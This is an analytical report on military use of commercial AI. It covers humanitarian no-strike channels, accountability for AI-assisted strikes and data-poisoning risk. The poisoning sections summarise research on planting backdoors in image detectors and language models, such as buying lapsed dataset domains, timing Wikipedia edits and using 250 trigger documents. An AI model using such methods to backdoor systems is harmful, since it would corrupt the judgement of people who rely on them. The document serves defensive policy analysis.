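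The argument for speed relies on competition with China. Stanley called a slowdown "unilateral disarmament" and said that the American and Chinese approaches to AI differ greatly. The remarks MeriTalk reports do not cover how Chinese forces connect their intelligence systems or whose models they use. The American accusation that six Chinese companies distilled leading US models suggests that Chinese developers think those models are worth copying, but it concerns companies and does not establish what Chinese forces do. The race may well be real, but the public evidence does not show that China is winning it by checking its data less.

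One practical weakness of the cautious version is that checking takes people. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon's office for responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible AI plan were unfinished in April, and that officials did not expect to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation. This evidence is indirect because the office does not screen data for poisoning, but a department that cannot staff its oversight may also struggle to inspect every feed.

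Hegseth wants more reciprocity, in which one part of the Pentagon accepts another's security approval. This saves each command from repeating the same review, but a flaw missed in that review reaches everyone who relied on it. In October 2026, almost six months after the agreements with the eight companies, Michael ordered a study of whether common approvals are feasible on classified networks, and of how suppliers get accounts and reach customer data there. The study may take a year, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks*.

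### Models that the buyer cannot inspect

The objection to commercial suppliers extends beyond their staff and networks to the models themselves. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker argue in *Mind the Gap* (2024) that using commercial foundation models inherently gives adversaries more ways to attack military systems. A foundation model is a general-purpose model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, that others adapt to their own tasks. Developers train these models partly on text and images scraped from the public internet or bought from data brokers. A military buyer can test the finished model's answers but cannot go through everything it learned from, so the buyer has no chance to find and remove a poisoned document.

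Khlaaf and her co-authors add that a classified network does not fully protect a military model, because the commercial model underlying it is open to the public. An adversary can recover some of the commercial model's training data from its answers alone, and can use the model as a ready-made surrogate for the military version. Fine-tuning on military data changes the military version, but it starts from the same parameters as the commercial one. Khlaaf and her co-authors conclude that it may be necessary to insulate military AI from commercial foundation models altogether.

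Defenders of commercial models can reply that systems built in-house are also open to attack, and work less well. They are right on the first point, because a government laboratory that starts from a public dataset inherits any poisoned data in it, and Conti's compromised engineer could work there as easily as in a company. But an in-house model has a real advantage, which is that an enemy has no public version to practise on.

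The evidence for the performance claim is weaker than its supporters suggest. Mazol compares user numbers and does not test the models against each other. One official told Vincent that he could do in 20 minutes with a commercial model at home what took four hours on government systems, but he blamed missing features, since he could not build agents on GenAI.mil or connect it to his inbox. Still, a government laboratory is unlikely to keep up in general language work with companies that release new models every few months. For finding launchers in overhead images, however, Khlaaf and colleagues hold that models built for one military purpose do better, and the armed forces own much of the imagery such models would need. The performance claim is therefore convincing for language models that answer analysts' questions, but much less so for detectors that mark objects in images.

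Buying from several companies helps only partly. If Gemini and ChatGPT give conflicting accounts of the same reports, the analyst knows to look again. But if both were trained on the same planted web pages, both may repeat the same falsehood.

### Old vulnerabilities with larger consequences

The Atlantic Council's 2026 report *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* concludes that military AI creates no vulnerabilities that differ fundamentally in kind from existing cyber risks. The Washington think tank worked with NATO's chief scientist and used interviews, a closed workshop and scenarios, so the conclusion is based on expert judgement and not on attempted attacks. DefenseScoop, however, quotes a warning that getting military AI wrong would "create a new class of vulnerabilities".

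Both descriptions can be defended. Armies have always fed each other false information, and poisoning a training set is another way to do it. But poisoning differs from ordinary cyber risk because trained models are so hard to patch. An armed force reassured by the Atlantic Council's phrase might assume that its existing routines for fixing software would be enough.

However, the report warns that the consequences grow once commanders depend on these systems, because interference with data or models can then impair an alliance's ability to see, decide and act. The systems' speed leaves people less time to notice a mistake. Their opacity makes it hard to tell a foreign attack from an ordinary malfunction, so a commander whose system stops detecting the launchers may not know whether the cause is the enemy or the weather. The report rates people as more vulnerable than data, algorithms or computing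 power, because they fall for phishing and lose skills that they hand over to machines.

In one of its scenarios, which bears directly on Hegseth's ranking of the risks, leaders overestimate the early benefits of AI, discount the long-term dangers, and race each other for advantages that do not exist. In a more hopeful scenario, disciplined cyber security and a resilient power supply keep the problems manageable. The report proposes an exclusive group of suppliers and rehearsed backup systems for passing information when the main ones fail, rather than recommending that NATO stay out. The backup systems would require money and training time, but a commander who has them can cut off a suspect feed during a battle and still receive reports.

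## The case for giving humanitarian bodies and independent examiners a channel

Suppliers and allies offer an armed force data and software that help it fight. Humanitarian organisations and outside examiners want a connection for other reasons. The two groups need different kinds of access, although people often treat their requests as one plea for openness. Humanitarian organisations need write access to enter the locations of hospitals, schools and aid convoys, which they want commanders to respect. Legislators, investigators and independent testers need read access, query access or both to see what a system did and how well it works.

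These requests carry almost opposite risks. A hospital administrator can file coordinates without learning anything about the system, but a false entry could protect an enemy launcher. Reading a targeting log changes nothing in the system, but a leak from an examiner could show the enemy which vehicles the software misses. An armed force can therefore grant one request and refuse the other.

### From an aid group's form to a no-strike list

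Just Security's *Humanitarian Notification in Gaza is Broken* distinguishes humanitarian notification from no-strike lists. Under notification, aid organisations tell the warring parties where their staff and buildings are and where their convoys will travel. Taking part is voluntary, and the UN's humanitarian coordination office, OCHA, usually runs the system. An armed force compiles its own no-strike list, which may include museums and religious sites as well as hospitals. Notifications can inform that list but are not added to it automatically.

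The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), since replaced by newer versions, set out how US forces manage their no-strike list. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, Palantir has built a check that searches the area around a proposed target for entries on the global No Strike List and any other lists the commander selects. A newly notified clinic can affect the check only if someone has added it to one of those lists.

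OCHA set up its Syrian system in 2014. *Syria, Deconfliction of Humanitarian Facilities*, Hamza's teaching case in the Red Cross's online casebook, reproduces a UN Board of Inquiry's account of how the system worked. Each organisation declared its own information correct, and OCHA forwarded it unverified to the international coalition, Russia and Turkey. OCHA did not send it to armed opposition groups or to the Syrian government, though it expected Russia to pass it on to the government.

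Since September 2019, OCHA has also plotted the coordinates on a map, returned the map to the organisation for confirmation, assigned a reference number and asked the warring parties to acknowledge receipt. The confirmation step catches mistyped coordinates, but it does not establish that the building is a clinic, because the organisation is confirming its own entry.

### Accurate coordinates in Syria

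The Board investigated seven incidents from April to July 2019. It found that OCHA had sent Russia accurate coordinates for health centres in Rakaya and Kafr Nabutha and a child-protection centre in Ariha. An explosion about 15 metres from the Rakaya centre put it out of service, and an airstrike brought down the walls of the Ariha centre. The Board thought it highly probable that the Syrian government had carried out the Rakaya strike, and that the government or its allies had carried out the Ariha one. It called their responsibility at Kafr Nabutha only "plausible".

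The fourth case Hamza reproduces is the Nayrab refugee camp, where projectiles killed eleven people. The Board suspected opposition fighters and had no sign that anyone had told them the camp was on the list.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the parties to the war had failed to meet their obligations to avoid attacking listed sites (UN News, 2020). The Board did not directly hold Russia responsible, according to The Moscow Times' *UN Refrains From Directly Blaming Russia for Syria Hospital Attacks* (2020). The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect objected that the Board's emphasis on OCHA's procedures deflected blame from the attackers. Physicians for Human Rights had corroborated 595 attacks on at least 350 Syrian health facilities by February 2020, and described bombing hospitals as a strategy of the Syrian and Russian governments.

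If that is right, better forms would not have saved the hospitals, and accurate coordinates may have helped the attackers find them. Just Security cites journalists who found that Russian or Syrian forces had struck 27 of 182 reportedly notified sites (about 15 percent) in eight months. That rate can't show whether notification raised or lowered the danger without a comparable figure for unlisted sites nearby.

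### Notification in Gaza

On 1 April 2024 Israeli forces struck a World Central Kitchen convoy and killed seven aid workers. The organisation had notified the military and followed a route agreed with it. Two months earlier, Israeli tank fire had hit a building housing staff of Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) and their families, killing two people, although the military had received and confirmed the building's coordinates.

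Another strike hit a compound housing medical teams after the UN process had given its coordinates to the Israeli military. The International Rescue Committee, whose team was inside, reports that UN investigators attributed the strike to a 1,000-pound guided bomb, most likely dropped by an F-16. The use of a guided bomb makes a stray hit less likely but does not show whether the crew had seen the coordinates. Middle East Eye's *Over 350 humanitarian sites and aid convoys hit in Gaza* reports that at least 357 notified sites and convoys were hit before the World Central Kitchen attack. Many of its sources spoke anonymously, so the total is less certain than the individual cases.

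Israel investigated the convoy strike quickly, concluded that its forces had broken their own protocol, and set up a new coordination cell. It published no findings on the MSF building. A senior aid worker told Human Rights Watch that he could not risk sending more staff because he could not rely on the system to protect them.

In Yemen, independent experts found that field commanders in the Saudi-led coalition routinely approved attacks without consulting the notification data, a problem that better forms would not have fixed either. US Central Command tackled this problem after American forces attacked an MSF hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. Just Security reports that the command began loading verified no-strike sites onto aircraft in advance, required staff to use the no-strike list in targeting decisions, and gave MSF a direct contact. Software could check every proposed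 target against such a list, which is a good reason to connect notification data to systems like Maven.

### A red cross that software can read

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is developing a digital counterpart to the red cross on a hospital roof. D'Cunha and Vignati, who advise the ICRC, describe it as an authenticated mark that would show attackers that a medical or humanitarian computer system is protected by law. They stress that it is not a cybersecurity tool. Like the painted cross, it depends on the attacker's willingness to respect it.

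*Digital Emblems* (Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues, 2026) is a draft set of requirements for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. A state or other competent authority would authorise emblem issuers, and an armed force could verify that an emblem was genuine and belonged to the asset carrying it. The check must not alert the asset's owner, since a force planning an attack would avoid any check that revealed its plans. A hospital must also be able to remove its emblem if it fears that the emblem is attracting attacks.

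In principle, then, software could recognise a hospital's server or its patient records as protected. But each emblem must currently identify its asset by an internet domain name. A targeting system could use a clinic's domain to confirm that the law protects the clinic's server, but not to identify the clinic's building in a satellite image. Fainchtein and colleagues list possible later uses in which emblems would include locations, including the flight plans of civilian aircraft. An emblem with a building's coordinates would be close to a notification that an army could verify for itself.

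A working digital emblem is some way off. The IETF working group must finish its requirements, then an architecture, then a protocol, and the requirements were still a draft in June 2026. The ICRC launched the project's second phase in Geneva in July 2026, according to the Order of Malta's *Global Launch of the Digital Emblem Project, Phase II* (2026). The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, plans a technical report for January 2028, listed as *Digital International Humanitarian Law Emblems*. States would then still have to bring the emblem into international law.

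Undetectable checks also make attacks harder to investigate. A hospital might be able to prove that its emblem could be found at the time of an attack, but only the attacker could prove that it had looked the emblem up and verified it. Investigators would therefore need access to the attacker's records.

### What investigators cannot find out

Even a simpler question may be impossible to answer from the US military's records. On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore of Central Command said Project Maven's algorithms had helped identify them. One strike, on a parked car in Iraq, killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. The military later accepted that it had killed him unintentionally and sent his family a letter of condolence.

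Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with The Independent, reports two replies from a military spokesperson about the strike. The spokesperson said in the first that an internal inquiry had found no indication of AI anywhere in the targeting, and in the second that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those Moore had described.

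Neither reply shows that an algorithm picked out the car, let alone that it made a mistake. The system may have kept no usable record, or the inquiry may not have looked for one. Either way, engineers cannot correct an error that nobody can trace to their software. Airwars, which has reviewed hundreds of US civilian-harm assessments, says the assessments have not examined the technology behind target selection.

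Legislators face a similar problem. Senate Democrats asked Hegseth whether AI had helped select targets in the attack on the Minab school, and Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) found no confirmation either way by March. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a Brennan Center report, argues that Congress and the public often lack even basic information about which systems the Pentagon is adopting, how well they work and whether their use follows the laws of war. The Pentagon's AI inventories are secret. Toh and Ayoub also question whether the Pentagon itself can get enough data from suppliers to monitor systems that the suppliers own. If it cannot, it needs better read access, just as outsiders do.

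The Pentagon has its own staff for this work, but it has cut their numbers. The DoD Inspector General (2026) evaluated how well the department had carried out its plan to reduce civilian harm and, according to The Intercept (2026), concluded that cuts had left the United States unable to protect civilians adequately. The department's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence went from 40 staff to nine during 2025 and scrapped a database of civilian-harm records, according to a report shared with The Intercept.

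In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways also point out that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover software that recommends targets to people. They propose extending the directive to require auditable logs, legal reviews and a named person accountable for each engagement in which AI generates targets or recommends lethal force. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that House members were pressing for governance of such software in June 2026.

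### False entries that shield real targets

The main military objection to a protected-site channel is that an enemy could register a launcher site as a clinic. If software barred strikes on every registered site, one false entry would protect the launcher and could also protect whatever stood nearby. With a search radius of 500 metres, for example, one entry would affect every target in an area of about 0.8 square kilometres. Many false entries would also lead staff to ignore warnings about registered sites, which would endanger real clinics.

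There is little evidence on how often this happens. In July 2019 Syria's UN ambassador claimed that armed groups had overrun every health facility in Idlib and turned them into military posts, prisons and arms depots. At Rakaya the Board found nothing to support the claim and concluded that the centre was providing health care when it was struck. But OCHA was not verifying entries at the time, so a carefully prepared false entry could have gone unnoticed.

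Armed forces and humanitarian bodies can limit the damage in several ways, some of which they have already tried.

| Design | What it limits | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted submitters | Floods of entries from unknown people | Partly tried: OCHA took entries only from humanitarian organisations, but they vouched for themselves |
| Map check and acknowledgement | Wrong coordinates and lost messages | OCHA's procedure in Syria since September 2019 |
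| Signed entries | Forged or altered entries | Proposed, as part of the digital emblem |
| Human review of each match | Automatic protection for a false entry | US staff consult no-strike lists; review of entries filed directly by outsiders is a proposal |
| Logs open to cleared examiners | Strikes that nobody can reconstruct | Proposed |
| Examination on a copy with test data | Exposure of current operations | Proposed; Rosen and Anderson-Samways suggest simulated "military ranges" for stress tests |

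Human review is the strongest answer to the objection. Suppose the system warns an officer that the launcher's yard is a registered clinic. The officer checks recent images, sees the launcher and rejects the entry. The false form has delayed the force, and a mobile launcher may escape during the delay. But a form does not change what the law protects, and OCHA told states that notification leaves their existing obligations intact. The officer may therefore reject a false entry, but must still spare a real clinic even if nobody registered it.

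This works only if the officer has time to look. McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard (2026), in *Speed, Scale and Disregard*, a report for the Norwegian Refugee Council, argue that AI already produces targets faster than people can validate them. Settling disputes in advance would help. The Board observed that nobody had systematically required the warring parties in Syria to accept that a listed site was humanitarian. If the parties had to accept or contest each entry when it arrived, staff could examine doubtful sites before a strike was pending.

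Vetting and signatures help limit the volume of submissions and the risk of forgery. A digital signature lets software check who issued an entry and whether anyone has altered it since, but an authorised organisation can still sign a false entry. Vetting also lets staff suspend a dishonest submitter and review all its entries at once, but it burdens small local clinics, which may struggle to get approval during a war. Narrower entries would reduce the area that a false one can shield, and the Board recommended listing specific buildings in a refugee camp instead of the whole camp.

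Engineers should also keep outsiders' entries out of the training data unless they have independently confirmed them. A false entry in a separate list affects one area until someone deletes it, but the effects of one in the training data are much harder to undo.

Examiners need different safeguards. They could measure how often the system mistakes launchers for lorries by testing a copy loaded with old or invented images, without seeing current intelligence. But a stolen copy would give an enemy an ideal surrogate, so cleared examiners would have to test it in a secure government facility, and the copy would have to stay there. Engineers would also have to disconnect the copy from the feedback loop.

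To learn what happened in the strike that killed al-Rawi, investigators would need a log showing which detections the analyst saw, where they came from and what the analyst did with them. Tests on a copy cannot show this. A cleared investigator could read the log entries for one strike without being able to query the model, which would reveal much less than general access to the system.

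## Can an outsider poison the training data without breaking in?

Published experiments suggest that how easily an outsider can poison training data depends on the kind of model. For some kinds, an outsider could plant a backdoor by publishing material that developers later collect, so securing the network would not protect the model. For others, poisoning would require control of a third of the training set. Few outsiders could manage that, so an armed force could safely accept data from many more sources.

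### How a backdoor forms

Suppose an enemy wants a vehicle detector to report its launchers as lorries, but only when they carry a certain painted pattern. Some of the training images must then show launchers with the pattern, labelled "lorry". Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce its errors across all the images, including thousands of clean ones in which ordinary launchers are labelled correctly. A model gets both groups right if it reports launchers as lorries only when the pattern is present, so training tends to arrive at this rule.

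Engineers then test the model on images they held back. If a share $q$ of the test images carries the trigger and the backdoor works on a share $s$ of those, the backdoor raises the measured error by roughly $q \times s$. Normally no test image carries the trigger, so $q$ is zero and the backdoor adds nothing to the error, however reliable it is. One triggered image among 10,000 would lower the measured accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points.

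Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, demonstrated this on handwritten digits, with a single bright pixel in the corner as the trigger. When they targeted one chosen wrong digit, the model gave that digit for more than 99 percent of the images with the pixel, while its error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. They then trained a detector on American road signs and labelled stop signs bearing a small yellow square as speed-limit signs. The detector misread 90 percent of the stop signs with the square, yet its average accuracy on clean signs fell only from 90.0 to 89.3 percent. When they photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck on it, the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95 percent confidence.

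However, Gu and colleagues assumed that the attacker was the contractor who trained the model and could therefore change any label. Someone who posts pictures online usually cannot change the labels. If an armed force's own staff label the pictures, they will mark a painted launcher as a launcher.

An attacker does not always need false labels. In a chapter on testing the US Air Force's AI, the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describe backdoor attacks that leave the labels unchanged. They also warn that camouflage and deception can poison training data even where cyber defences are strong. For example, if the trigger pattern appeared on many real lorries, honest labellers would mark them as lorries, and the model might learn to associate the pattern with lorries. The association could easily stay weak, though, because the model can already recognise a lorry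 by its shape and gains little from learning the pattern.

### Altering web datasets from outside

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined how an attacker could get poisoned data into a training set, a question that hundreds of earlier papers on data poisoning had not looked at closely. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, because storing and republishing the images would be expensive and legally risky. Each developer downloads the images later. By then some website owners have let their domain names lapse, and whoever buys a lapsed domain controls what the next developer downloads from it.

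Carlini and colleagues found that, for less than $60 a year, an attacker could control at least 0.01 percent of the images in each dataset they priced. In LAION-400M, which has about 400 million captioned images, that is about 40,000 images. They bought several lapsed domains for each of ten datasets, returned only error messages, and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

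To measure the damage safely, the researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. They left the captions unchanged and replaced only images whose domains they could have bought for $1,000 in total. The poisoned images made up 0.00025 percent of the dataset, and the attack succeeded 60 percent of the time in making the model misclassify one chosen image. This was a targeted error rather than a backdoor, but it shows that an outsider can plant a specific mistake without control over the captions.

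Their other method is to make a false edit to Wikipedia just before one of its periodic snapshots. Developers train on these snapshots, and their timing is predictable. Volunteers usually remove vandalism within minutes, but the false edit stays in the snapshot after they have removed it from the site.

Carlini and colleagues also checked whether anyone had already bought domains for this purpose. They searched two datasets for domains whose owner and pictures had both changed, and found a speculator showing advertisements but nothing malicious. The search covered one method of poisoning and ended in 2022, so it is weak evidence about what a state might do. After their warning, the maintainers of six of the ten datasets added cryptographic hashes, short codes that let a developer check whether a picture has changed. Three newer datasets came out without hashes.

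### 250 documents

Language models train on so much text that a small amount of poisoned text seemed likely to be too diluted to have an effect. Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1 percent. A model with 13 billion parameters might train on 260 billion tokens, which are words and word fragments. At 0.1 percent, the attacker would have to supply 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiment described next.

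Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether larger models need more poisoned samples. The team came mainly from the company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. In the main runs, the amount of training text grew with model size, so the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

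The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each began as an ordinary document, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in random tokens. The documents were meant to teach the model a harmless behaviour, producing gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured the output's perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted the attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50.

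The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training tokens. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned finished models to answer harmful requests after a trigger. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

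A likely reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so training on it does not counteract the poison. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model must be trained on poisoned items in a certain number of successive steps. This would also explain why putting many poisoned items into the same step made each one less effective.

They inserted the documents themselves, so the experiment does not show that an outsider's documents would reach a real training set. They rely for that on Carlini and colleagues, whose work suggested that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's tokens. The altered tokens would make up about 0.27 percent of Dolma, a common training set for language models. That is more than a thousand times the share that sufficed for the 13-billion-parameter model, so enough might remain to poison a model even if developers filtered out nearly all of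 the altered text.

It is less clear whether the backdoor would survive the further training, on examples of good answers, that turns a raw model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues did not test this for their gibberish backdoor, and they call earlier findings inconclusive. In a related experiment, they taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened this behaviour. Producing gibberish is also very simple. A backdoor that made an assistant leave one brigade out of its summaries, and otherwise answer normally, might need many more poisoned examples. The leading commercial models are almost certainly much larger than 13 billion parameters, although the results do not suggest that size alone would protect them.

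### A third of the images

The closest published test on military targets, *AutoDetect*, gives a very different impression. Large public datasets of military vehicles are scarce, so Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, built a small one, MilCivVeh, from material online. It has 1,456 images with 2,438 marked objects, each a civilian car, military truck or tank.

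They attacked two versions of YOLO, a widely used family of object detectors, with a modified form of an existing method called BadDet. They added a small coloured patch to some of the training images and relabelled the objects in those images as military trucks. If the attack works, the detector labels every object in any image containing the patch as a truck. They varied the patch from 10 to 50 pixels across, so the results below are given as ranges. The F1 score accounts for both missed objects and false detections, and 100 is perfect.

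| Training images poisoned | Detector | Attack success rate (percent) | F1 score on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | YOLOv3 / YOLOv10 | – | 94.2 / 94.9 |
| 20 percent | YOLOv10 | 5.2–10.0 | 87.9–92.2 |
| 30 percent | YOLOv3 | 17.3–28.9 | 77.4–86.0 |
| 30 percent | YOLOv10 | 17.3–39.4 | 79.9–86.1 |
| 40 percent | YOLOv3 | 35.0–52.2 | 62.0–75.1 |
| 40 percent | YOLOv10 | 37.1–49.5 | 64.6–76.7 |

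The attack rarely worked more than half the time, and when it came close, the detector did so poorly on clean images that an ordinary test would have exposed the problem. Liezenga and colleagues also noticed that the detectors often mistook objects for trucks at least as frequently in clean images as in patched ones. The false labels may therefore have made the detector less accurate in general without teaching it to respond to the patch, in which case the attack hardly created a backdoor.

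They then tried to find the poisoned images before training. Three detection methods borrowed from factory inspection did no better than chance on a large collection of everyday photographs, and a fourth was little better than chance on the military images. These methods look for small defects in near-identical products, whereas photographs of vehicles differ in almost every way. PAD, a method designed to find adversarial patches, did well on the military images but poorly on the everyday photographs.

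Their own method, AutoDetect, uses an autoencoder, a model that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. When trained on ordinary photographs, it rebuilds unusual patches badly. AutoDetect averages the rebuilding error within each small square of an image and flags the image if its highest average is far above those in a set of images known to be clean. AutoDetect scored 0.941 on MilCivVeh, and PAD scored 0.902. The score is the chance that a random poisoned image is rated more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

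These scores are for patches 25 pixels across. On everyday photographs, AutoDetect's score fell to 0.503 for 10-pixel patches. Liezenga and colleagues doubt that such small patches could poison a model, but in their own tests the most successful attack on YOLOv10 at 30 percent poisoning used a 10-pixel patch. This may be chance, since the results varied so much from one patch size to the next, but it would be unwise to assume that patches too small for AutoDetect to find are harmless.

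Liezenga and colleagues acknowledge that most of their pictures were taken from the ground, whereas military systems often use aerial images. They also added the patches digitally instead of photographing real ones.

### Fixed numbers and fixed shares

How much easier language models seem to poison than vehicle detectors depends partly on whether one counts the poisoned items or measures their share of the training data. A larger dataset helps the attacker if a fixed number of poisoned items is enough, because they make up a smaller share of it, but it helps the defender if the attacker needs a fixed share, because that takes more items. The table compares a requirement of 250 items with a requirement of 30 percent.

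| Images in the training set | Share needed if 250 items are enough | Items needed if 30 percent is necessary |
|---|---|---|
| 1,456 | 17 percent | 437 |
| 100,000 | 0.25 percent | 30,000 |
| 400 million | 0.00006 percent | 120 million |

In MilCivVeh, 30 percent is at most 437 images, and fewer in practice because the team held some back for testing. That is about as many items as Souly and colleagues used. Since Liezenga and colleagues varied the share within a single small dataset, their results cannot show whether the share or the number matters. Neither experiment shows whether 400 patched images among a million would teach a detector the patch just as well without reducing its accuracy on clean images, or whether they would have no effect.

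The Dutch results do show that a small dataset is hard to poison unnoticed with false labels. An enemy would have to supply several hundred images in a set of fewer than 1,500, and a few people could look through the whole set in a day or two. That is good news for an armed force that trains a detector on its own carefully labelled pictures. But the results are little guide to the risk for a commercial language model. Its developers collect billions of documents, too many for anyone to read through, and a few hundred bad ones could matter.

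### Pre-trained models and analysts' corrections

An attacker who cannot reach a small, well-guarded dataset may be able to poison the pre-trained model engineers start from. Liezenga and colleagues report that military developers increasingly use pre-trained models and open datasets because working without them is extremely slow and sometimes impossible. The YOLO detectors in their experiment were pre-trained.

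Gu and colleagues tested this route with road signs. They imagined a user who downloads the backdoored American detector and retrains it on clean pictures of Swedish signs. Following common practice, the user kept the early layers, which recognise general shapes, and retrained only the last ones. The new model was right on 74.9 percent of clean Swedish signs, compared with 72.7 percent for a model built from an original without the backdoor, so a user who compared the two on clean pictures would have picked the backdoored one. On signs with the trigger, the backdoored model's accuracy dropped to 61.6 percent. When Gu and colleagues strengthened the connections to the parts of the network that responded to the trigger, accuracy fell to 45.1 percent on triggered signs and 68.3 percent on clean ones.

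The backdoor survived largely because the user kept the layers that contained it. Retraining the whole model on clean data might weaken it more, as the experiment with English and German suggests. But Souly and colleagues found that backdoors that had worked equally well faded at different speeds depending on how the team had planted them, and they had too few cases to explain why. So a buyer cannot assume that a fixed amount of clean training is enough.

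The buyer also cannot easily check a finished model, because a tester who does not know the trigger has to search for it among countless possible patterns or phrases. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, created the TrojAI programme to develop ways of detecting such hidden behaviour.

An outsider could also poison a model through human feedback. Souly and colleagues cite work in which 100 poisoned examples in the later stage of training were enough to make a language model treat chosen phrases as negative, and other work that planted a backdoor through the human ratings used to train assistants. They note that developers often get such material from outside contractors, whom an adversary might infiltrate, though researchers have done much less work on how practical this is.

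Cleared analysts who correct a targeting system are harder to reach. An outsider would have to deceive them, for example with decoys convincing enough that they approve the system's detections. Each decoy they approve adds one wrong example to the next round of training. To plant a backdoor this way, an enemy would probably need analysts to misjudge hundreds of detections containing the same trigger, and any of the analysts might notice the pattern. Deception through feedback is therefore more likely to make a model slightly worse than to give an enemy precise control of it. A dishonest analyst could do much more, but that would be an insider attack.

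### What the sceptics tested

Many officers and engineers doubt that any of this would work in a war, and Zhang and colleagues at RAND gave the most detailed support for that doubt. They studied input manipulation, not poisoning, but their results matter here because a backdoor also needs a trigger in the field.

On a computer, their attacks cut the accuracy of a simple image classifier from 73 percent to 8 percent when the attacker knew everything about it, and to 18 percent when the attacker knew neither its design nor its training data. They then printed patterns designed to hide a vehicle, attached them to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone at a remote site. The digital versions had reduced detection to almost nothing, but the printed ones stopped working once the drone was above about 100 feet, because the camera could no longer make out the pattern. They estimated that an enemy might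 need patterns the size of football fields at realistic surveillance distances.

Cruder tricks often did better. Metal reflectors on vehicles impaired a radar detector, but it performed almost as well as before once the researchers retrained it to account for them. In a test of software that identifies speakers, a carefully computed distortion cut accuracy from 82 to 70 percent, while lowering the recording quality cut it to 32 percent.

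Zhang and colleagues left out attacks that alter the data digitally. They reasoned that an enemy would first have to break into the network, and could then do worse things than change a few pixels. Carlini and colleagues have since answered that argument for training data, which an attacker can poison by buying a lapsed domain, without breaking in.

Distance is still a problem, because a backdoor in an overhead detector works only if the camera can pick up the trigger, and a launcher fills a tiny part of a satellite image. Gu and colleagues photographed their stop sign from close by. Unlike the makers of RAND's printed patterns, a poisoner can freely choose the trigger, and might choose one that stays detectable at a distance and in poor light. But neither Gu and colleagues nor Liezenga and colleagues tested this from the air.

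Zhang and colleagues also recommend combining sensors, but warn against simple majority votes. They cite the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, when two of its three sensor systems failed to identify her correctly.

Doubts about laboratory results have persisted. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) cites the RAND work for the view that academic attacks may fail in real situations. DARPA, the US defence research agency, has a programme called SABER on the security of battlefield AI. In the programme's rationale, reproduced in Lifeboat Foundation's *SABER Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness* (2025), DARPA accepts that research has confirmed the theoretical risk of poisoning, but notes that researchers usually test attacks under unusually well-controlled conditions.

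The objection about distance is much weaker for language models, because the trigger can be a phrase, which is the same in a social media post as in a laboratory. An enemy would still need to get the poisoned documents past the developer's filters, have the backdoor survive later training, and get the phrase into something the military system reads. Open-source collection makes the last step the easiest.

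## Can an outsider mislead the system through what it reads in operation?

A sound model still gives wrong answers if someone feeds it false information, and much of what a military system reads comes from people and equipment outside the armed force's control. An outsider can send false signals to a sensor, plant a document for the system to retrieve, or hide an instruction in text that a language model will read. These attacks usually need less preparation than poisoning the training data, and they are easier to undo once noticed.

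### False positions at sea

Large ships carry Automatic Identification System (AIS) transponders, which broadcast each ship's name, position and course by radio. Companies collect these broadcasts and sell them as a feed. Fortune's *The Strait of Hormuz is a data problem not just a military one* (2026) points out that AIS has no built-in check on what a ship transmits.

A ship's track can be false even if its crew is honest. The ship's AIS transponder takes its position from satellite navigation such as GPS, so sending a fake satellite signal from the shore, known as spoofing, makes the ship broadcast a false position. Jamming, which drowns out the genuine signal, can also corrupt the reported position. Someone elsewhere can also transmit in the name of a ship that is not there. In June 2021, AIS showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and a Dutch frigate approaching Russia's naval base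 at Sevastopol, while webcams showed both ships moored in Odesa. Software that relied on AIS alone would have wrongly reported a NATO provocation.

The shipping association BIMCO reports in its *Industry Guidance on the Safe Management of Vessel Transit* (2026) that attackers have placed fake AIS echoes near a ship's course to make its crew turn or change speed.

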